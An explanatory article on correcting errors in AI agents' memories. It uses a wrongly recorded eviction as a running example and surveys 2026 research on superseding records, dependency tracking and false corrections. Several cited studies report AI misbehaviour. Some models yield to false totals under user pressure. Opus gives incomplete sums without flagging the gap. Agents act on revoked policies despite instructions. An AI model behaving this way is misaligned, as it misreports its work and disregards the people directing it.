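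This design suits a change of address, but Dana's old record was never true. Her assistant would hold both "evicted in 2023" and "the court dismissed the 2023 case", and a search about evictions would probably find both. In tests reported in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), agents that retrieved both an old and a new value averaged them, asked the user, or picked the old one, because they had no dates or sources to help them choose.

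*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an outdated statement reduces a model's accuracy. Two fairly small models answered every question correctly when given four statements that included the current fact. When the researchers replaced one irrelevant statement with an outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5 and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B.

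A memory that only adds entries can be worse than no memory. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) ran 50 simulations in which an agent had to choose the right tool for each of 160 tasks. Partway through each run, they changed which tool was right without telling the agent. After the change, the agent with an add-only memory succeeded at 21% of the tasks, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory. In a similar test where user preferences reversed, the agent with an add-only memory succeeded 14% of the time and the agent with no memory 84%.

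The reason is that a record does not become less relevant when it becomes false. It still matches the question, so the search keeps finding it. Zhou and colleagues show that the memory does net harm when

ξη > b

where ξ is the probability that the search returns the outdated record, η is the probability that the agent then follows it, and b is the benefit of the records that are still correct. A fixed program, not a language model, played the agent in these tests, so they show how the harm arises but not how often a real agent would suffer it. Poikarayil's results are better evidence on real models.

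Dana's assistant could easily be in this position. If it had no memory of her housing history, it would have to ask her whether she had ever been evicted, and she would answer correctly.

### Replacing the error

Overwriting a memory leaves the model with only one version of it. In *Building Agents with Memory*, an older course on the software that became Letta, a user who had introduced herself as Sarah tells the agent, "My name is actually Bob", and the agent replaces "Sarah" with "Bob" in its core memory. Core memory is always in the model's context, according to Letta's *Memory blocks (core memory)*, so no search can bring back an older version.

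*When Does Memory Help?* tentatively recommends overwriting for facts that people revise, such as addresses and schedules. Zhou and colleagues also ran a test with a real language model in which the text stated each new fact outright. Overwriting scored 89%, as high as their own more elaborate system, while the add-only memory scored 58%. But the software can't write down the right answer until somebody supplies it. Overwriting did no better than adding in the test with the tools, where the software recorded a new tool only after it had worked and kept the old record until then.

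Overwriting can also damage other records, since a model often decides which ones a correction affects. *StaleBench* (2026) tested a method in which a model keeps, rewrites or deletes each of the five stored facts closest to a new statement. The model deleted facts about unrelated subjects, and later searches found no version of 13% of the facts. If Dana's correction deleted a true note about her brother's court case, she and her brother might never notice.

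The software can also fail to overwrite old values. *MoM* (2026) tested an overwriting version of Mem0 on long streams of changing facts. Mem0 made only 8.6% of the changes examined, and its share of outdated answers rose from 44% to 59% as the history grew. A system that demoted old values instead of deleting them kept this share between 4% and 7%. The comparison is a little unfair because Mem0 was designed for conversations.

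Letta now saves every change to an agent's memory in git, the system programmers use to track versions of their files, along with a short message describing the change (Letta, *Context Repositories*). Someone could therefore restore a note that the agent had wrongly replaced, or find out when "evicted in 2023" first appeared.

### Keeping the old record out of use

Superseding a record means marking it as replaced by a newer one while keeping the old one in the history. MilaMem, a research prototype that Goel and colleagues built for their tests, treats each memory as current, superseded or removed. If a search matches a superseded memory, MilaMem can return the newer version instead. This could work well for Dana, because a question about evictions closely matches the false record, which would lead the agent to the dismissal.

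*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026) reports that superseding old facts reduced errors from outdated information to about zero. Zhou and colleagues' similar system succeeded at 95% of the tasks after the right tool changed. Most of its failures came just after the change, because by default it waits for at least three results before it withdraws a record. That default is sensible when an agent learns by trial and error, but a court order should take effect the first time the agent receives it.

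Superseding only works if the software recognises that two records are about the same thing. Zhou and colleagues give each record a key, such as the name of a preference, and compare records with the same key. When they corrupted 20% of the keys, success fell from 95% to 78%. An agent that filed the eviction under "housing" and the dismissal under "legal matters" might keep using both. Their system also answered no questions correctly in the longest history they tried, while the add-only memory answered 35% correctly.

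### Is the record out of date, or was it never true?

Zep's *Facts* lists four dates that Zep stores with each fact: when the fact became true, when it stopped being true, when Zep recorded it, and when Zep marked it as invalid. The last two could help Dana in an appeal by showing that the agent still held the false record when the landlord refused her, for example if he refused her on 10 November and the agent withdrew the record on 24 November.

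The other two dates can make an error look like something that was once true. The *Temporal Model* for Graphiti, Zep's open-source software, explains that when a new fact contradicts an old one, the software records the old fact as ending on the date the new one begins. This is right for someone who changes jobs. But if the software treated the dismissal in May 2023 as the new fact, Dana's record would become "evicted, March to May 2023", as though she had been evicted and later allowed back. Zep warns that its dates do not establish that a fact is true.

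A memory therefore needs separate ways to record that something is no longer true and that it was never true. *Fortunate Recall* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) describes a memory in which each fact is active, superseded, expired or retracted. Dana's eviction should be marked "retracted", while a flight she has already taken would be marked "expired".

Neither this list nor MilaMem's has a status for a record that is still in dispute. Mullick and Tüzün's system comes closest, because it keeps both versions when its confidence that they contradict each other is low. For example, "thinking about moving to London" does not replace "lives in Istanbul". But keeping both versions in use caused trouble in the add-only memories.

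While the landlord is still checking Dana's claim, the software needs to enforce a "disputed" status, since some models in Kwon's earlier tests ignored a label alone. The software could keep the record, attach her statement, and leave both out of searches until he decides. If he rejects her challenge and resumes using the record, her statement should appear wherever the record does.

### What a correctable record contains

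The table shows the screening agent's record of Dana as it might look today, and the two records that should exist after a correction.

| Field | Before | Old record, corrected | New record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement | Evicted in 2023 | Evicted in 2023 | Eviction case filed in March 2023, dismissed in May 2023 |
| Source | None | Page from a data company's list of "Evictions" | Court order |
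| Speaker | None | Data company | Court; copy sent by Dana |
| Dates | 2023 | Recorded 3 November 2026; withdrawn 24 November 2026 | Case ran from March to May 2023; recorded 24 November 2026 |
| Confidence | None | Low, because the list omits outcomes | High |
| Status | Active | Retracted, never true | Active |
| Links | None | Replaced by the new record; the risk score of 72 used it | Replaces the old record; rests on the court order |

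The agent has to save the source and the speaker when it first writes the record. Nobody can reliably add them years later, when the source page may have changed or disappeared.

The links show what else needs checking after a correction. In one experiment, accuracy was 90.7% when researchers corrected a fact but left a conclusion drawn from it, and 99.6% when they also removed the conclusion (*When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, 2026).

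Existing products store several of these fields. Mem0's records have creation and last-update dates and can include a source (Mem0), and its software now also returns a field showing who a memory is attributed to (Mem0). Zep's *Graph Overview* describes links from each fact to the messages or documents behind it. A talk at the AI Engineer (2026) conference described also recording which messages or documents led the software to withdraw a fact.

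There is some evidence that such fields improve answers. On 516 questions that Mullick and Tüzün wrote about current and outdated facts, their system passed 76.9%, compared with 61% for Mem0. A simpler version of their system did about as well. It dropped the elaborate categories but kept generic information about each fact's status and timing.

### Keeping the source or the conclusion

When space is short, memory software tends to keep the conclusion and drop the evidence for it. In *Reclaim Evaluation*, Kwon (2026) tested how this affects later corrections.

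In one of the problems, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, so the true total is $46. Kwon planted a false note that the pens came to $27, which led the model to a total of $55. Kwon then sent follow-up messages that relied on the wrong figure. After that, a new session began with only a short memory note from the old one. Kwon told the model that the pens subtotal was wrong, but didn't give the right figure, and asked for the corrected total.

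The reclaim rate is the probability that the model now gives the right answer:

RR(π, g) = Pr[M(m, δ) = y* | drift]

M is the model, m is the note, δ is the correction and y* is the right answer. "Drift" means the model had first accepted the wrong answer. The policy π determines what the note keeps, and g measures how much of the original material survives, from 0 to 1.

Kwon compared three policies under the same length limit. The first kept the conclusion, so the shortest note contained only the $55 total. The second kept the prices and quantities and dropped the total. The third kept the conclusion and added filler until the note was at least as long as the one with the prices, to check whether extra text alone helped. The table gives the reclaim rates at g = 0.1, including rates for a set of logic puzzles.

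| Task and model | Conclusion | Conclusion and filler | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Arithmetic, Grok 4.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Logic, Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 9% | 79% |
| Logic, Grok 4.3 | 50% | 50% | 96% |

The zeros are unsurprising because nobody can recalculate a bill without the prices. Grok did better on the logic puzzles because the conclusion sometimes contained a clue to the answer. When the notes had room for everything, keeping the source gave no consistent advantage.

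Without the source, Grok and Llama declined to answer every time if the note was empty, but when it contained the wrong conclusion, Grok gave a wrong total in 57% of trials and Llama in 17%. Kwon tried eight models, and the four from OpenAI and Anthropic declined in both conditions. But when Kwon required those four to fill in a number field, they repeated the old wrong total 72% to 100% of the time if it was in the note. The numbers they made up with an empty note never matched the old total. Many application forms have a compulsory yes-or-no question about past evictions, so a cautious assistant might still repeat the error there.

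Kwon also tested false corrections. When the note included the source, Llama and Grok reached the true total every time, even after a message blamed a part of the calculation that was right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 also resisted when a user insisted that the total was definitely $55. Without the source, the two Claude models usually declined to answer, but they adopted the false total in 9% and 3% of trials, respectively.

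Strong models resisted persistent pressure better than weak ones. When the user repeated the false total over four turns, both Claude models, Sonnet and Opus, kept the correct total in every trial, while Llama accepted the false one every time. When the user supplied made-up calculations to support the false total, Opus rejected it in every trial, Sonnet in 90%, and Llama in 27%. Keeping the source therefore helps a model reject a false correction, but a weak model may ignore the source.

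These results apply most directly to corrections like "that can't be right", which don't give the right value. Dana can give it, by telling her assistant that the court dismissed the case. When Kwon supplied the correct total, Llama and Sonnet always accepted it, even without the source, but Opus accepted it only 22% of the time and otherwise declined to answer. The source matters more when someone can't supply the right value. Aisha, for example, may know that her debt-to-income ratio is wrong but not what it should be. If her bank kept a record of her individual debts, it could recalculate the ratio.

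### Where keeping the source fails

The whole source has to fit in the note, because the reclaim rate fell to zero as soon as one purchase was missing. A 300-character note could hold about five purchases. When the note was incomplete, Opus added up the remaining purchases and gave the result without warning in all 96 trials. Adding a line on how many of the original purchases the note still held made Opus flag the gap or decline to answer in 94 of 96 trials, but Llama did so in only six. It is safer for the software to recalculate the answer from each note before saving it, a check that caught all 456 incomplete notes.

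The memory writer also has to identify the source. When Kwon mixed in items that the customer had considered but not bought, and the software kept whatever came first, eight such items were enough to displace the real purchases. Some judgements have no compact source. "Unreliable tenant", for example, may rest on years of small incidents, and Kwon did not test judgements of this kind.

Real memory software did worse than the hand-made notes. With Mem0's notes, the models recovered the right total only 9% to 12% of the time, partly because the notes contained an average of 38 numbers that were not in the original conversation. Asking the memory writer to keep whatever someone would need to recalculate the answer raised recovery rates to between 49% and 88%. On arithmetic, the rate reached 100% when Sonnet both wrote and read the notes.

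The advantage also held on τ-bench, a customer service test. Across eight models, agents recovered the right action in 76% of trials when the note kept the customer's request and in 6% when it kept only the mistaken outcome. Most of Kwon's problems are artificial, but this result supports the basic advice to keep information that can't be worked out again.

### History or privacy?

Kwon notes that the problem does not arise if the software keeps the whole transcript and can look things up in it. But this is the worst option for privacy, because a source often reveals more than the conclusion drawn from it. "Prefers aisle seats" is harmless, but the message behind it may describe a bladder condition. A source may also describe bystanders. The GDPR requires organisations to keep no more personal data than they need, and the possibility of having to correct a mistake later could be used to justify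 keeping almost anything.

Kwon found that the notes that kept the source were no longer than the others. This makes the conflict look smaller, but length is a poor measure of privacy, because one line from a medical letter can be more sensitive than a page about restaurants.

Deletion can also be misleading in products that promise a complete history. When a user asks MilaMem to forget something, it hides the matching memories from searches but keeps them in its raw log, and it does not check that every other mention is gone. Letta's *Introduction to Stateful Agents* presents it as an advantage that the software stores messages in a database where "they are never lost". Mem0 has a delete command, but developers can also give a memory an expiry date. After that date, ordinary searches skip the memory, but a program that has its ID can still fetch it (Mem0).

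An agent should treat "that's wrong" and "forget that" as different requests. If Dana reports an error, the agent should stop using the false record but keep it for a while, with enough of its source to explain the mistake and find what depended on it. If she asks the agent to forget a true but private fact, it should also delete the source and the old versions. In Letta, that would mean removing the text from the git history, since deleting it from the current file leaves it in earlier versions.

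The software can usually support corrections without keeping a full transcript. It could save the sentence a record came from and discard the rest of the conversation. For a public document such as a court register, it could save the web address and the date it read the page, although the page might later change. It could also move old versions to an archive that the agent cannot search, and delete them after a fixed period. Once the landlord has let the flat, he has less reason than Dana's assistant to keep any of this.

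### When a deleted error comes back

Deleting the record completely creates a different problem if the agent collects information by itself. Suppose the landlord's agent erases "evicted in 2023" and everything connected with it. When Dana applies for another of his flats, the agent searches the web again, finds the same list of "Evictions", and writes the same record. Nothing in its memory shows that she has already corrected it.

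Keeping the correction may not prevent this. Software that favors the newest information will let the website's false claim supersede the true record, because the agent read the claim after the court order. The software has to compare the evidence behind the two records as well as their dates.

A suppression list is a more direct remedy. Companies that send marketing often keep a list of people who have opted out, so that they do not add them again when they buy a new address list. An agent could similarly keep a short list of claims it must not store again and check each new record against that list.

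The closest test is of a filter that Goel and colleagues added to MilaMem. A language model checked each new fact against a rule such as "Do not retain the user's health information" before the software stored it. With the filter, MilaMem later recalled at most 16% of the forbidden facts. But the filter also blocked some permitted facts, and recall of permitted facts fell from 100% to 84%. The rules covered whole categories, so the test does not show how well a filter would stop one specific false claim.

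Dana's entry on such a list would have to be narrow. A rule against storing anything about her and evictions would also stop the agent from recording the court order that clears her, or any real eviction in future. The entry could cover only the claim that a landlord evicted her in 2023, and let the agent reconsider if it found a court judgment confirming it.

The list is also a record about Dana, and anyone who reads it will learn that someone once linked her to an eviction. The software could store a scrambled code in place of the words, but a simple code would match only the exact wording, and an agent may phrase the same claim differently each time. If Dana is content for the landlord to keep "eviction case filed in 2023, dismissed", that record can also keep the error from returning, provided the agent checks it before accepting the website's claim again. If she wants him to keep nothing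 about the case, he will still need some trace of it to stop his agent from collecting the error again.

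## How does a correction reach conclusions already drawn from the error?

Suppose the landlord's screening agent read "evicted in 2023", concluded that Dana was a "high-risk tenant", and then added the note "ask for a double deposit". Dana sends in the court order and the agent corrects the eviction record, but the conclusion and the note remain. When the landlord asks for a draft lease, the agent searches its records for the deposit, finds the note, and asks Dana for twice the usual amount. The note doesn't mention evictions, so the search may not return the correction.

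The second and third records are derived records, conclusions or summaries that the agent wrote from other records. Propagation means extending a correction to the derived records and copies based on the error.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons*, measured how often an agent acts on old conclusions when a correction doesn't reach them. Their agent published items such as software libraries, each of which passes verification only if everything it depends on passes too. In long simulated chats, a user might mention that a signing key was no longer valid, and much later ask the agent to publish a library that depended on that key. The agent's memory still held a note that the library had passed. With an ordinary memory of separate facts, the agent published 62% of the items that failed because of something they depended on, relying on notes that had all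 been true when the software wrote them.

A more attentive model would not solve this. When the agent relied on an outdated note and its search had found nothing about the failure, it published 645 of 657 items. When the search had found a record about the failure, the agent still published 199 of 318 items. So showing the landlord's agent the court order next to "ask for a double deposit" might not be enough.

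### Following the links

The usual remedy is dependency tracking, in which the software records what each conclusion depends on. Suppose the landlord also requires a guarantor for any applicant who has been evicted or earns less than three times the rent, and Dana earns 2.5 times the rent. The dependencies in her file then form a small graph.

| Record | Rests on | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
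| 1. Evicted in 2023 | Data company's list | Retracted |
| 2. Income is 2.5 times the rent | Payslips | Unchanged |
| 3. High-risk tenant | Record 1 | Withdrawn |
| 4. Ask for a double deposit | Record 3 | Withdrawn |
| 5. Ask for a guarantor | Record 1 or record 2 | Kept |

The agent saves the links in the middle column when it reaches each conclusion, while the evidence is still in its context. When Dana's correction arrives, the software follows the links forward from record 1 to records 3, 4 and 5. It immediately takes all three out of use so that the agent cannot act on them in the meantime.

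The software then checks each conclusion, starting with those closest to the error. "High-risk tenant" has no support left, so the software withdraws it or has the model judge Dana again from the remaining facts. If the software withdraws the rating, it also withdraws the double deposit. The request for a guarantor still follows from her income, so the software puts it back into use. The order matters because if the software checked the deposit first, it would find "high-risk tenant" still in the file and keep the deposit.

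An agent can withdraw "high-risk tenant" without recording "low-risk tenant" in its place. Logicians call this contraction, and *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes it as removing a belief without asserting its negation. The court order shows that Dana was not evicted, but it does not prove that she will pay the rent.

The second support also has to be independent of the first. If the agent had found the eviction on two websites that bought the same list, it might count them as two supports and keep the rating after Dana had disproved one. The links therefore need to go back to the data company that sold the list, not just to the websites.

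### Truth maintenance and databases

Computer scientists worked out most of this decades ago. According to McAllester's *Truth Maintenance* (1990), Jon Doyle described a "truth maintenance system" in a 1978 master's thesis at MIT. The system was a separate module that stored a justification for each of a problem-solving program's beliefs and withdrew beliefs whose justifications failed.

Doyle (1983) later called "reason maintenance" a "less deceptive name" than "truth maintenance". Such a system checks whether a conclusion still has a reason behind it, so it will keep a false conclusion if nobody questions the premise.

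Johan de Kleer's 1986 version tracked which sets of assumptions each conclusion depended on, so a program could consider several possibilities at once. This could help while a dispute is open. The landlord's software could work out that the request for a guarantor holds whether or not Dana is right about the eviction, and use only that record until the landlord decides.

A similar problem arises in databases that store results calculated from other data, such as total sales by region. *Maintaining Views Incrementally* (Gupta, Mumick and Subrahmanian, 1993) presented an algorithm that counts the ways each stored result can be derived. In Dana's file, the correction would reduce the count for the guarantor from two to one, so that record would stay. The count for "high-risk tenant" would fall from one to zero, so that label would be deleted.

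A database can identify exactly which entries went into a total. In an agent's memory, a language model has to infer from ordinary text how new evidence relates to old records (*PACMI*, 2026), and it can get this wrong.

### Are the links complete?

Wang and colleagues built a memory called Tether, which records which items each stored verdict depends on. If any of those items fails, Tether marks the verdict as unsettled, and the agent has to check again. With Tether, the share of failing items that the agent wrongly published fell from 62% to 0.3%, and the agent needed 37% fewer checks than one that verified everything. Discarding every stored verdict after any failure was just as safe but took 32% more checks than Tether.

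In those tests, the user explained what an item depended on in the same conversation where the agent checked it. The error rate rose to 9.4% when the explanation came in a separate conversation before the check, and to 22.1% when it came in one after the check. Nearly all of these errors came from missing links. The agent wrongly published 1 of 370 failing items whose links were complete, and 40 of 81 where a link was missing. A landlord who asks for a rating one day and explains his rules the next could easily cause links to be missing.

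A weaker model also recorded fewer of the links and failures, and Tether's error rate with it was 30% even in the easier test. Wang and colleagues advise verifying everything when an agent must not make a single mistake and its links may be incomplete.

Most memory products don't track dependencies. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) tested six existing systems after a source had changed or disappeared, and 70% to 94% of the affected records remained available to the agent. The paper's own method first withdraws every affected record, which brings this figure to zero, but that result is guaranteed by design because the researchers gave the method a complete map of the dependencies.

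After a correction, the method rebuilt 45% of the potentially repairable records in one set of tasks and 33% in the other. The rest stayed withdrawn. Dana is probably better off with no rating than with a false one, unless the landlord is suspicious of applicants without a rating.

Models are bad at working out afterwards which conclusions depended on an error. For *RECON*, Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi (2026) wrote 24 fictional criminal, medical and financial case files in which, for example, a witness retracts a statement. They asked models which conclusions then fail and which still hold because of other evidence. The better of two models answered 82% of these questions correctly when it had the full map of dependencies, compared with 18% for the best system without the map. Some of this gap is due to format, since the map was structured data and the case files were long narratives.

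If links are missing, the software can look for likely ones and test them. *TRACE* (2026) first lists many pairs of statements that might conflict, then checks each pair against the original observations. For example, a confirmed change of destination can invalidate a recommendation for the old destination, but a later chat about train travel does not invalidate an itinerary.

### How many conclusions need repair?

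A conclusion drawn from an error can still be correct, as in the guarantor example. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* tested how often such conclusions need repair. In 50 simulated runs, an assistant monitoring a supply chain received 24 facts, six of them false. It used fixed rules to answer yes-or-no questions, stored its answers, and drew on them for later questions. The researchers replaced each false fact 20 steps after it arrived.

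In the experiment mentioned earlier, an outdated conclusion left in memory cut accuracy from 99.6% to 90.7%. When the researchers replaced it with an unrelated conclusion of the same length, accuracy was 99.1%. So the harm came from the conclusion's content, not from the extra text.

In the study's terms, a stored conclusion v needs repair if

y_v ≠ F_v(X)

where X is the set of facts after the correction, F_v(X) is the answer that correctly follows from them, and y_v is the answer in memory. With one of the two models tested, this was true of 682 of the 2,630 cases in which a conclusion descended from a corrected error, or about a quarter.

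The software therefore needs only what the researchers call a certificate, a set of supports that is enough by itself to guarantee the conclusion. For the guarantor, either the eviction or the low income would be enough. When the researchers asked a model to list only the records that materially supported each conclusion, the resulting links led to about half of an error's descendants in the longest chains, but they led to 95% to 100% of the conclusions that had become wrong. The same number of links chosen at random led to only about two-thirds of those conclusions.

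Linking a conclusion only to facts whose removal alone would have changed it missed about 16% of the wrong conclusions. In Dana's file, either the eviction or the low income was enough for the agent to ask for a guarantor, so neither would be linked to that decision. If both facts later turned out to be false, nothing would prompt the software to reconsider the guarantor. Linking either one would prevent this, provided that the software looks at all the relevant facts whenever it recalculates, which is another reason to keep sources.

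Selective links needed 44% to 57% fewer recalculations than the full set, with almost the same accuracy. However, the main model used about 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) per run to identify the links, which saved only 2,000 to 2,500 tokens of repair work. Selective links are worthwhile only if recalculating takes a lot of computation or recording links takes little.

The figure of a quarter also depends on the rules, many of which allowed several routes to the same answer. In a second test, on public questions that require looking up one fact to find the next, 94% to 100% of the affected conclusions changed. In 38 cases where an update made a stored conclusion wrong, one model was 92% accurate with no stored conclusions and 55% accurate when the wrong one was kept. The other model's accuracy fell from 97% to 76%. Dana's double deposit resembles these cases because it depends on a single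 chain of facts.

Summaries are harder to correct. If one paragraph about Dana mixes her income, the eviction and a remark about her dog, a change to any of them means checking the whole paragraph. An agent that stores each claim separately can correct only the one that changed.

### Noticing a change and getting the new answer right

A memory system can detect that a conclusion is out of date but replace it with another wrong one. *MemShift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests detection and replacement separately. It simulates a year of emails, messages, calendar entries and other records for each of 20 people. For each person, the memory holds 42 simple items, such as an employer's name, and six that apply the person's own definitions. For example, "important contacts" are people with whom the person had at least a certain number of one-off meetings in a recent period.

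The researchers then revised records, deleted them or changed a definition. They also tried switching the model that wrote the memory and moving the memory to another program. The share of affected items that are right after a change is

(1 − m)r + ma

where m is the share of changes the memory misses, r is the share of recalculated items that are right, and a is the share of the missed items that are right anyway.

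After a change of definition, a memory system that detected none of the changes was right on 7.5% of the affected definition items. Another system detected nearly every change and used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to work out the new answers, but it was right on only 6.7%. Scoring only the final answers would not show that the first system needs better detection and the second needs a better way to recalculate. When an exact calculation replaced the model, the second system got every recalculated definition item right.

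None of the four small models got more than a quarter of the changed-definition items right, while exact calculation never fell below 91%. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, got 50% right from the records that a search selected and 92% when it could see every relevant record. Qwen got 7% right with every record. It did much better when it wrote a short program to apply the definition, though the programs sometimes returned answers based on deleted records.

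This suggests that a landlord with a fixed rule, such as "high-risk means evicted in the past five years", should have a program apply it. If he later shortened the period to three years, nothing in Dana's file would change, but every rating based on the old rule would need checking. Database researchers have studied this problem too, including Gupta, Mumick and colleagues in *Adapting Materialized Views after Redefinitions*.

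Links can also miss evidence that arrives later. When Xu and colleagues linked each item only to the records the model had cited, the memory missed 17% of the changes after records were revised and 32% after a definition changed. Most of these misses involved a new record that should have counted or an old one that had dropped out of the time period. If the agent rated Dana as high-risk partly because she had no reference from a previous landlord, a good reference that arrived later would not alter anything the agent had cited. To catch it, the software would have to link the rating to references in general. But links can be too broad. When the researchers linked each item to whole sources, such as the calendar, the memory needlessly recalculated over 99% of the items that had not changed.

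### Changes that no record states

There is nothing about deposits in Dana's court order. *MemDerive* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of change implicit, because the new answer doesn't appear in any new record. In the paper's example, a company counts an employee's business trips abroad. Someone cancels her hotel in a foreign city and books one in her own country, so the count falls from three to two, though the new record is only about hotels.

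The benchmark has ten fictional scenarios about travel expenses, shopping and university degrees, with 4,692 events and 1,503 questions. A program computes every correct answer and the steps leading to it. To test updates, the researchers asked 132 of the questions at five points in each history and examined 106 cases where the correct answer had changed.

Four memory systems, including Mem0, updated 82% of answers when a new record stated the new answer, but only 41% when the change was implicit. These figures count only questions the system had answered correctly before the change. Only 18 of the 106 changes were explicit, so the 82% figure is rough. The systems preserved over 90% of the answers that should have stayed the same, so updating was the main problem.

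Plain searches of the original records did better on implicit changes, updating 63% of them. Over all 1,503 questions, a keyword search led to correct answers 58% of the time, compared with 30% to 48% for the memory systems. The same model reached 96% when it received exactly the right records. The memory systems often held the facts they needed but did not retrieve them together. Some had also lost the rules. When asked directly for a rule, Mem0 supplied it only 17% of the time. Without the landlord's rule on guarantors, a memory system cannot work out whether Dana still needs one.

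Despite these results, one reason for an agent to store its conclusions about people is to save money. Answering all the questions cost $74 with keyword search and $9 to $38 with the memory systems, because those systems gave the model less text to read. But a landlord with a few dozen applicants would save very little. His agent could store only the facts and judge Dana afresh whenever he opens her file, so that correcting a fact would leave no outdated rating behind. This seems the better default for judgements about people.

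### What tracking cannot reach

Links inside one memory do not extend to copies of its contents elsewhere. The landlord may have sent "high-risk tenant" to an insurer or to another company's agent. Even if the law requires him to notify them of the correction, their software may not record which conclusions used the rating. Xu and colleagues found that a memory exported with its dependency information worked as well in a second program as in the first. Without that information, the copy did not detect later changes. Pasting a summary from one assistant into another also loses the links.

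An agent can also copy an error back into its own memory. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested five memory systems and found that all five sometimes returned facts marked as revoked. Agents acted on revoked policies even when instructed not to, and what they then wrote to memory kept the problem going. These new records can look like fresh evidence for the old error.

Software also cannot undo everything the agent has done. Withdrawing "ask for a double deposit" does not refund the money, and the landlord may already have let the flat to someone else. If the agent logs which records led to each action, the software can at least list the actions that someone should review. The landlord could then return half the deposit. The log should also note that he asked for it by mistake. Otherwise, another agent could take the true record "paid a double deposit" as a sign that Dana was a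 risky tenant.

An error is hardest to correct inside a model. Dana's false eviction record could end up in one if a screening company trained its own model on old dossiers. The model's parameters contain no list of links from the error to the conclusions drawn from it. Researchers can edit a single fact by changing some of the parameters, but related facts do not reliably change with it. *RippleEdits*, a set of tests that Roi Cohen and colleagues published in 2023, showed that leading editing methods often failed to update those related facts.

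More recent work still uses these tests. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) gives the example of editing a model to name a different person as the sibling of the musician Prince. The model should then also change its answers about the profession of Prince's sibling and about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, since Prince founded the label. Its other answers about Prince should stay the same.

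An edit can also change too much. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) explains that changing someone's birthplace may alter other facts about that person, or seemingly unrelated facts that lie close to the edited one in the model's internal representation. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) measures this closeness by the angle between the vectors (lists of numbers) that represent two facts. If two close facts should change in compatible ways, editing one can help correct the other, but if they should change differently, the edits can conflict.

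The effects of an edit therefore depend on how the model represents facts, which may have little to do with which conclusions were drawn from which facts. Removing Dana's eviction from a model could leave the label "high-risk tenant" in place and distort accurate information about her. A company that wants to be able to correct its agent's information about tenants should keep that information in the agent's memory and out of the model's training data.

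## How can an agent tell a true correction from a false one?

Dana is right that the court dismissed her eviction case, but the landlord's agent can't tell that from her message, because a tenant who really was evicted in 2023 could send the same one. An agent that rejected every correction would keep "evicted in 2023" in Dana's record, but if it accepted every correction, people could falsify their own records and other people's.

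### Who asks for false corrections?

Some people who ask for a false correction are honestly mistaken. A tenant may think the court dismissed her case when she settled it, or a user may misremember when he changed jobs. They will probably withdraw the request when they see a document that shows what happened.

Others want to erase a true but unwelcome fact. A tenant with a real eviction might say it belongs to a stranger with the same name. This is hard to deal with because real victims of mistaken identity say the same thing.

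False corrections can also come from someone other than the affected person. An ex-partner could impersonate her. A rival could lie without impersonating her. For example, someone competing with Dana for the flat could tell the landlord's agent that her court order is fake.

Checking identity stops many impersonators, but it doesn't stop people from lying about their own past. If a correction concerns a court case, looking up the case in the court register would expose a false claim, whether it came from a liar, a rival or someone who made an honest mistake. For public facts, then, whether a claim is true matters more than who made it. People also write on someone else's behalf for legitimate reasons, as many do when they help elderly parents with paperwork.

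### Abuse and wrongful refusal in older systems

Credit bureaus have handled disputed records for decades. ProSight, a financial industry association, describes "credit washing", in which people falsely blame identity theft for their own debts. Bureaus must stop reporting such a debt while they investigate, so the person's credit score tends to rise. The Federal Trade Commission no longer requires a police report for identity theft claims.

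The closest official figures are for complaints to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). It received 6.6 million complaints in 2025, up from about 350,000 in 2019, and 5.8 million of the 2025 complaints were about credit or consumer reporting (*Consumer Response Annual Report*, 2026). Companies returned about 469,800 complaints, or about 8% of those the CFPB had forwarded, because they suspected fraud. They also returned 302,200 as duplicates and 63,200 because of an unauthorised third party. The CFPB blames language models and AI agents for helping "bad actors" flood the system, but it doesn't estimate how many complaints these tools wrote.

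Returns for suspected fraud reflect companies' suspicions, and one credit bureau made more than 90% of them. The bureaus probably receive similar complaints, since people can complain about several at once. The total may therefore reflect that bureau's policy more than the number of people who lie.

Identical wording is weak evidence of fraud too. Frank on Fraud's *How Copy-Paste Credit Washers Wrecked The CFPB Database* reports that over 5,000 people in 32 states filed the same melodramatic account of identity theft within about ten months. Credit repair firms appear to be behind these complaints, but some real victims may have copied the same template. The CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) found that the bureaus use templates as well, sending some replies almost word for word more than 1,000 times.

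Credit bureaus also refuse true corrections. ProPublica describes Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant whose credit report listed a $240,000 student debt that belonged to her ex-husband. Her score fell by about 85 points. She eventually sent a letter in which the loan's account manager confirmed that she was not responsible. TransUnion, which screens requests to catch impersonators, replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the request came from her.

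ProPublica also found that Experian resolved nearly 20% of complaints in consumers' favour in 2024 but less than 1% in 2025. Experian says that it investigates all legitimate complaints and that many are not legitimate. But legitimate complaints are unlikely to have almost disappeared within a year, and all companies together reported relief for 40% of credit reporting complaints in 2025. The CFPB found that companies had defined relief in different ways, which may explain part of the gap.

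Courts do not always side with identity theft victims who try to correct their credit reports. *What States Can Do Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), by the consumer advocacy group NCLC, describes a Florida case in which the bureau and the lender refused to clear the victim's report even though the thief pleaded guilty to identity theft and fraud. The court ruled in favour of the bureau and the lender.

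Search engines face similar requests. Since a 2014 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, Europeans have been able to ask them to stop showing certain pages in searches for their names. Google reported in 2018 that people had asked it to remove about 2.4 million pages and that it had removed about 43%. People can also ask Google to remove pages that are true but outdated, so the requests it didn't grant were not necessarily false corrections.

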